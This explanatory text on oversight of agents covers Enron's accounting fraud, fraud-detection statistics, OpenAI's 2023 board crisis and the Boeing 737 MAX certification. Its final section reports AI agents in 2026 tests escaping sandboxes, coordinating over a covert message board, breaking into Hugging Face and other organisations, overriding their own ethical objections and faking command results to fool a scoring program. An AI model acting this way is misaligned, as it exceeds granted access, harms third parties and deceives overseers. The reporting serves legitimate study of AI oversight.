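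| Check | How it restrains executives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Directors approve large decisions and can dismiss the chief executive | Executives decide much of what directors read, and often help to choose the directors |
| Audit | An outside accountant tests the company's figures | The company pays the auditor, who wants to keep the client |
| Disclosure | Investors can see profits, debts and executives' private dealings with the company | A true statement can be too obscure to understand |
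| Share-based pay | Executives gain when shareholders gain | Executives also gain if false figures raise the share price before they sell |
| Takeover | A buyer can acquire a badly run company cheaply and replace its managers | Managers can set up legal defences, and false profits make the company expensive |
| Fiduciary duty, the legal duty to serve the company loyally and carefully | Shareholders can sue | Courts seldom second-guess an honest business decision, and insurers usually pay the settlement |
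| Criminal law | Executives who commit fraud can go to prison | Prosecutors have to prove intent, often years later |

Pay tied to the share price can give executives a motive for fraud. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy a million shares at $40 each. If honest accounts would put the share price at $50, her options are worth $10 million. If she can push the price to $80 by hiding losses, they are worth $40 million. Once she has sold her shares, other shareholders bear the loss when the price falls. The hired manager who faked success exploited his bonus in the same way.

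### Enron

Enron was an energy trading company in Houston. Its shares were together worth more than $60 billion at the end of 2000, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

Enron's board looked unusually strong. Most of the directors came from outside the company, and Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. In 2000 the magazine Chief Executive ranked the board among the five best in the country. The directors had the skill to read a balance sheet, so a lack of it does not explain what went wrong.

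Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by placing them in separate legal entities. Under the rules of the time, it could leave an entity off its balance sheet if an independent outsider controlled the entity and had invested at least 3% of the entity's capital at its own risk. For some of Enron's most important deals, the supposedly independent outsider was a partnership run by Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer.

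Enron's code of conduct restricted such conflicts of interest, but the board waived it for Fastow three times between June 1999 and October 2000, which in effect let him negotiate with Enron on his own behalf. The directors thought that someone who already knew Enron's assets could close deals faster than a stranger. As a safeguard, they told Enron's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer to review each deal. But those two worked with Fastow every day, and they mostly checked that a deal had the right signatures, without asking whether Enron was getting a fair price.

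Some of the deals were hedges that passed no risk to an outsider. Suppose Enron owns technology shares worth 100 and pays an entity to cover any loss on them. The shares fall to 40, so the entity owes Enron 60, and Enron reports no loss. But the entity's main asset is a block of Enron's own shares, which Enron gave it. If Enron's share price falls too, the entity cannot pay. An inquiry by Enron's board after the scandal broke found that such hedges had inflated the company's reported profits by almost $1 billion in just over a year.

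The same inquiry found that Fastow earned at least $30 million from his partnerships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. In one deal in 2000, Enron gave up cash and options worth $70 million more than the shares it got back. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reports that the deal let a Fastow family foundation collect $4.5 million about two months after he had invested $25,000. Two other employees each invested about $5,800 and received about $1 million. Fastow had told the board that he would gain nothing from Enron's shares. The directors did not find out how much he was making until October 2001, after newspapers had begun to write about the partnerships.

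His agency rent was tiny compared with the $60 billion that shareholders lost, though much of that value had existed only because the accounts were false. Thousands of employees also lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from the audit and another $27 million from consulting and other work for the company. Carl Bass, a specialist at Andersen's head office who ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to several of Enron's methods. Enron's executives complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off the account. The consulting fees probably made Andersen more reluctant to upset Enron, but the audit fees alone would have given it a powerful reason not to.

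The people who exposed Enron had no formal duty to oversee it. In September 2000 the journalist Jonathan Weil reported in the Wall Street Journal that energy traders were booking profits based on their own estimates of what long contracts would earn. James Chanos, an investor who makes money when share prices fall, read the article and then Enron's accounts. The footnotes disclosed dealings with a partnership run by a senior officer, but Chanos could not work out what they meant even after reading them repeatedly. He bet against the shares and suggested the story to Bethany McLean of Fortune, who asked in March 2001 how Enron made its money.

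In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay asked Enron's usual law firm, which had worked on some of the deals in question, to look into her warning. The firm agreed not to re-examine the accounting and found no need for a wider investigation. Watkins was right, but her warning did not cause Enron's collapse, because her letter became public only in January 2002, after the bankruptcy.

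In October 2001 Enron announced a large loss, and the Wall Street Journal described Fastow's partnerships in detail. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, opened an inquiry. In November Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. A rival, Dynegy, had agreed to buy the company but withdrew within weeks. Fastow later served about five years in prison and Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive, about twelve. Ten outside directors paid $13 million of their own money to settle a lawsuit.

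Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Chief executives and finance chiefs now have to certify their company's accounts personally, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The act set up a public body to inspect auditors, who had largely inspected one another until then. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

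### Who finds fraud, and how much they miss

The way Enron's fraud came to light was fairly typical. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry-specific regulators played a larger role in detecting fraud than investors, auditors and the SEC. In the version published in 2010, employees brought 17% of the cases to light, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

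These shares understate what auditors do, because they count only scandals and miss the cases where an auditor makes a company correct its figures before publishing them. Still, the pattern suggests who is in a position to notice problems. Employees see the work as it happens, and a trade regulator knows what a hospital or a power plant ought to cost.

Dyck and colleagues found that access to information and money both made people more likely to expose fraud, whereas concern for reputation had little effect except on journalists covering big stories. In health care, where American law lets whistleblowers keep part of what the government recovers, employees exposed about 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. Without such a reward, speaking up usually leaves employees worse off. Most of those whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or had their duties changed. In 2010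 Congress offered similar rewards to people who report financial fraud to the SEC.

A study of detected fraud does not show how much fraud goes undetected, but Enron's collapse gave the same three economists a way to estimate this. Arthur Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen was no longer an auditor. All its clients had to find new auditors, and investors, short sellers and the press were suspicious of them, so wrongdoing that would normally have stayed hidden was much more likely to come out.

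Suppose investigators find fraud at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often and investigators caught every case among the former clients, then they normally catch one case in three.

The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their estimates of the normal detection rate ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on what they counted as misconduct. They prefer 33% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%), which is based on the accounting problems a new auditor would be most likely to find.

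The calculation depends on Andersen's clients having been no more likely to commit fraud than other auditors' clients. Before 2001 they were no more likely to be caught, and their accounts did not look more suspicious on standard tests. From 2004 to 2006, once the extra attention had faded, investigators again caught the two groups at about the same rate. The estimate of hidden fraud is too high if Andersen's clients were nevertheless more prone to fraud in ways nobody had noticed, and too low if, as seems likely, some fraudulent clients escaped detection even in 2002 and 2003.

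If one in three cases is detected, about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and about 41% misstate their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical errors. "Fraud" is a loose term here, because companies nearly always settle these cases before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive. The 10% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. It uses the detection rate for accounting problems, although the economists separately estimated a rate of 47% for the wider class of securities fraud. Using 47% would lower the estimate to about 7%, but they treat 47% as an upper limit because the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients probably failed to expose some frauds that had little to do with accounting.

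The economists estimate the annual cost of fraud at 1.6% of the value of American public companies, or $254 billion in 2004. Complying with Sarbanes–Oxley cost companies about $20 billion a year. They estimate that the act would pay for itself if it prevented about one fraud in ten, but they do not show that it prevented that many.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain how a board can have the right to make every decision but make few of them itself. In their model, the agent looks for a good project and recommends the one he likes best. The principal may investigate too, and if she learns enough, she chooses for herself. Otherwise she approves his proposal, because picking a project blindly would probably be worse.

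Suppose a board's best project is worth 100 to the board, and the chief executive's favourite is worth 60 to it on average. The board learns enough to choose for itself in 30% of cases. In the other 70%, the chief executive chooses if he has found his favourite, which happens 80% of the time. The board therefore makes 30% of the decisions and the chief executive 56%, and in the remaining 14% neither knows enough to act. The board's average return is about 64, before subtracting the value of the time it spends.

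If the directors worked harder and understood 60% of the cases, their return would rise to about 79, provided the chief executive searched as diligently as before. But he has less reason to search when they are likely to overrule him. If his success rate fell to 50%, their return would be 72. A principal who wants an energetic agent may therefore leave him some real authority.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to the agent, including urgent decisions and a principal with too much to oversee. They observe that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it because no time is left. Enron's board held about five regular meetings a year, and its committees often had an hour or two to consider very complicated deals.

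### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and owed its duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. In a statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

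Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

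In an interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine it. In testimony for a lawsuit in 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from one other executive, and he had not checked it with some of the people involved.

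The company's account comes from a law firm, WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, finances or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also noted that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or hearing his response. Altman rejoined the board and admitted that he should have handled a dispute with Toner better.

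The accounts agree that the directors no longer trusted what Altman told them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board in that position loses real authority because it can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. This helps explain why the directors acted, but not why they failed. They had made up their minds and used their legal right to decide, and in the model such a decision is final.

The OpenAI board's decision to fire Altman did not settle the matter, because the directors needed other people to keep working under it. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that the outcome of a dispute may also depend on bargaining power and on the wish to keep key staff. Both favored Altman. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and those shares would be worth little if the company fell apart. Microsoft's offer to hire them meant that they could leave together and lose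 less. Each signature on the employees' letter threatening to quit also made the next one safer, much as officers in a coup join the side they expect to win.

OpenAI's directors might have avoided reinstating Sam Altman if they had published their evidence or found a successor whom staff would accept. They named two interim chief executives in three days, and the first, Mira Murati, soon signed the staff letter demanding his return.

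The reversal arguably did no harm. The employees had worked with Altman more closely than the outside directors had, and nearly all of them wanted him back. If he was a good chief executive, they corrected a mistake. But people with shares to sell are poor judges of whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission, and most of the employees had not seen the board's evidence. The reversal was also incomplete, since Altman lost his board seat for almost four months and had to accept the investigation.

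In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, which owned about a quarter of the corporation, kept the right to appoint and remove its directors. If the nonprofit's own directors ever want to dismiss a popular chief executive, they will still need a way to respond if staff threaten to leave.

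### Corporations as superhuman agents

Some people think the corporation itself, not just its executives, is an agent more powerful than those who try to control it. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs". He thinks we have ordered them to maximise profit and have only nominal control over how they do it. Directors and executives could in principle restrain the company, but share options reward them for pursuing profit too.

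One of his examples is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid painkiller OxyContin as non-addictive and persuaded regulators to limit the planned warnings. Purdue was eventually punished, but by then most of the damage was done. The sanctions were also slow to work. A Purdue company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction, and in 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to further crimes, some committed as late as 2017.

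Jensen and Meckling would reject this description. They see a firm as a legal fiction, a web of contracts among individuals, and think asking about its goals is as mistaken as asking about the goals of the wheat market. This is a useful warning, because particular people had to draw up particular accounts before "Enron" could deceive anyone. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody controls the wheat market, and a web of contracts can also produce harm that no single person chose.

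Corporations are superhuman in some ways but not others. A large company has far more skill and information than any one person. It can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do, work on thousands of problems at once, and outlive its founders. But it is usually slower than a person, and people make its plans, so an outsider of ordinary ability can understand them once someone explains them. Chanos and McLean very nearly understood Enron's from its published accounts.

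Corporations are also watched by organisations of comparable scale, including governments, courts, newspapers and rival companies, some of them larger than the corporation itself. A corporation also has to act through employees, any of whom may go to a journalist or a prosecutor. Even with these advantages, the overseers seem to miss about two frauds in three, so it is fair to say that they control corporations only in part.

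Few corporations have had armed force. The main exception was the British East India Company, which by the early nineteenth century ruled much of India with a private army larger than Britain's own. Parliament put it under government supervision in 1784, ended most of its trading monopoly in 1813, and took over its territory and troops in 1858, after a major rebellion. Parliament could do this because the company's directors and shareholders lived under British law and needed a British charter. The people of Bengal, whom the company kept taxing through the famine of 1770, had no such power over it.

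## The aviation regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

No regulator could afford enough engineers to check every part of a modern airliner. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft as safe before airlines can carry passengers in it, but the agency leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees.

### Checking your employer's aircraft

Suppose Boeing has to show that a new wing flap will not jam. Its engineers test the flap and write up the results. Another Boeing employee, called an authorised representative, then decides on the FAA's behalf whether the results satisfy the rules. Boeing pays this employee's salary, but the FAA remains responsible for the aircraft's certificate.

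The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the FAA delegates because it has limited staff and the manufacturer's engineers know the product in detail. Delegation also saves public money and spares the company a wait for a government engineer. In 2005 the FAA set up a programme that authorises whole companies, which gave it less say in choosing the representatives. By 2019 the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for some 1,500 representatives.

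The FAA meant to delegate the certification of familiar, low-risk designs and handle novel or critical ones itself. On the 737 MAX, it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91.

A representative who rejects a design may delay his employer's aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors warned that a company with so much money at stake would not always judge its own designs correctly, and that later audits were unlikely to find the mistakes.

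### Software that pilots did not know about

The MAX was an update of a model the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, and it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

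The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air.

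In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed.

Aviation rules require failures to be rarer the more harm they could do. A failure that a crew can manage may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only once in a billion. Flying eight hours a day each, the 387 MAX aircraft in service by March 2019 would have flown about 1.1 million hours a year. For that fleet, the first rate allows about 11 failures a year and the second allows one in roughly 900 years.

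Boeing judged that a crew could manage a false activation of MCAS in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". At least four authorised representatives knew about this test. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to.

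At first, MCAS could act only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly if the sensor kept reporting a high angle. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

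Within hours of that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

The FAA had planned to approve the main safety assessments covering MCAS, but it delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of another in January 2017. It certified the aircraft that March. Boeing says it told the FAA many times about the wider role of MCAS, and that FAA staff saw the system working in test flights. But Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the change.

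### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not the use of the switches. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

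The FAA reminded pilots how to use the switches, but its directive did not mention MCAS. In December, FAA staff forecast that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said this forecast already assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which was due by July 2019. Fifteen crashes over several decades would mean one every two or three years, so officials may have thought they had time.

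On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, which brought the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The pilots had cut the power to the stabiliser, as the FAA advised, but could not move it by hand at that speed. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

China and Indonesia grounded the MAX on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA insisted it had no basis to ground the aircraft. Canada grounded it on 13 March, citing satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights, and the FAA did the same later that day.

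### Missing facts or misplaced loyalty

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A company may gain millions from a favourable rule that costs each member of the public very little, so the company tries much harder than the public does to influence the regulator. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry, or come to see its problems as their own.

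A regulator who depends on a company for information may be entirely loyal to the public and still approve a dangerous design. One way to tell this dependence from regulatory capture is to look at what officials did once they had the facts.

Before the first crash, the FAA's engineers mostly lacked the facts about MCAS. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that gaps in it led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), a panel of regulators from several countries had already found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. More staff and a duty to disclose would have helped.

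By December 2018 the FAA knew that MCAS was dangerous, so ignorance doesn't explain its decisions after that. In March 2019, foreign regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, even though they had less information. The House committee's staff attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture and described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's certification staff in 2020, 56% thought that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

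The committee also highlighted the career of Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety at the time of the crashes. He left a senior FAA post in 2013 for a trade group that represents Boeing, and returned to the FAA in 2017. But he was away for most of the MAX's certification and played no part in approving it, so his career cannot explain why the FAA missed the flaw.

The evidence of capture has weaknesses. A manager who overrules an engineer may have a good reason, and a regulator may sincerely want more data before it grounds an aircraft. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, staff of the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee also found improper influence, concluding that Boeing had interfered with the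 FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran these tests after both crashes, when it had strong reason to be careful.

Dependence therefore seems to explain the approval of MCAS better than capture does. The evidence for capture comes mainly from other disputes and from what happened after the first crash. The two also reinforce each other, since an official who hears about an aircraft mostly from its manufacturer may adopt the manufacturer's view of the risk.

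### New rules and a missing door plug

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. HSToday reports that this time the agency itself judged whether the design changes met the rules, instead of delegating that work to Boeing. MCAS now compares both sensors and can activate only once each time they report a high angle.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them, and the FAA must approve the representatives a company chooses. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows larger penalties for companies that pressure representatives. Earlier penalties were tiny for a company of Boeing's size. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases that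 involved such pressure.

Boeing also agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors later accused it of breaking the agreement, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair some rivets, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. The workers had not recorded the removal, so an FAA inspector could not have found the mistake in Boeing's paperwork, just as a judge cannot find an unrecorded search in the FBI's files.

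The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day and limited MAX production to 38 a month. Its administrator, Michael Whitaker, admitted that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision. It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct recurring problems.

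By then the FAA had begun to trust Boeing again. In May 2025 it gave Boeing three more years of authority to certify on the FAA's behalf. In September it let Boeing resume some of the final safety checks on new MAX aircraft, which FAA inspectors had done alone since 2019, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month. Also in September, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, alleging among other things that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that the representative thought did not meet the standards. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to old aircraft models, as Boeing did with MCAS.

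### Why flying is still so safe

Despite these failures, the FAA oversees one of the safest forms of transport. US airlines made more than ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and one passenger died in an accident in those nine years. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes.

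Better engines, navigation and collision warnings explain much of this improvement. But engineers also had unusually good information about what to improve, because a crash is hard to hide. It leaves wreckage, flight recorders and a list of the dead. The deaths in Bristol were easier to miss because the babies died one at a time and were already ill. Crash investigators are also independent. The NTSB has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975 and can only make recommendations, so it has no certification decisions of its own to defend.

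Near misses can provide the same lessons without the deaths, if people report them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1976 NASA began to collect confidential reports from pilots and others. NASA removes the names, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The Lion Air captain's report in 2018 was incomplete, and the next crew crashed without having the full information.

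Pilots have a personal stake in safety because they are on board, and airlines and manufacturers have a financial one. The MAX crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and its chief executive lost his job. These incentives did not stop MCAS, because the pilots didn't know it existed and Boeing's managers underestimated the danger.

Someone also has to act on the reports. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. It was the first major crash of a US airliner since 2009. The NTSB found, from data the FAA already had, that helicopters and airliners had come extremely close to each other near the airport 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024.

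## AI agents that broke bounds in 2026, and the remedies proposed

OpenAI, like the FAA, had records of near misses before its most serious accident. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had first seen agents bypass restrictions in May.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

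OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software so that it could choose safeguards before release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. The agent could install software from an internal server but was not supposed to reach the internet or contact other agents. OpenAI had switched off the protections it applies to the models customers use, because those protections would have hidden what the models could do.

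OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to a training run on 12 May. An agent that needed a missing file left a note on the software server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time.

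On 26 June agents gained administrator powers over the server, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but those on call advised that the test need not stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it crashed. Staff revoked the agents' access, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or why it mattered, and agents built a new one the day after the tests restarted.

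On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed on the internet. The break-in began on 11 July, and in under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator control of several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

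OpenAI discovered its involvement because agents had also attacked its own network, which set off an alarm on 19 July. Its staff connected the two attacks on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI also has software that monitors the reasoning its models write out before they act, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert might not have been enough, because staff had received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

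### Why 700 agents joined the attack

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests used the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

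Most of the trouble came from tasks that the agents could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

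The agents divided up the work. One of them issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The agents, many of them copies of the same model, mostly joined at once, whereas officers in a coup often wait to see who will win. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

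Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and joined anyway. One stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few refused, one of them calling the attack "clearly unethical", and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Training had apparently given the models something that works like a conscience, but it restrained only a minority of the agents on the board.

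Agents also falsified parts of the record that investigators rely on. METR found commands whose recorded results were fake in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples it found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. But METR could not rule out having missed better fakes.

METR's inquiry had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that, apart from what the report discloses, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The inquiry did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The researchers could not run the main model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also acknowledge that, as they wrote, they considered whether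 companies would invite investigators in again.

The agents were faster than OpenAI's staff and better at some kinds of hacking, including finding previously unknown flaws. But they planned poorly, crashing the server they depended on, getting in one another's way and misjudging the scoring program. Once the staff understood what was happening, they could still switch the agents off. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down every model in the family, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

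### How often it has happened

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues report in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest breach may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

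Meta has disclosed a similar escape. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases in the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Cross also cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). Anthropic's search found roughly one incident per 47,000 transcripts. The rates are hard to compare because an agent can misbehave on the internet only if a test gives it access.

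Companies may also know of many more incidents than they publish. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 cases public (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. These counts probably cover very different things, from an agent trying a forbidden address to a break-in.

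The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until staff intervened.

No court has tested these claims. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and argues that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem all large developers share.

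### Shopping for the rich

The July agents were taking a hacking test, which is an unusual job, but researchers have also tested how faithfully language models carry out ordinary errands. Phelps and Ranson deliberately set up a conflict of interest in their 2023 shopping study, though such conflicts can also arise unintentionally.

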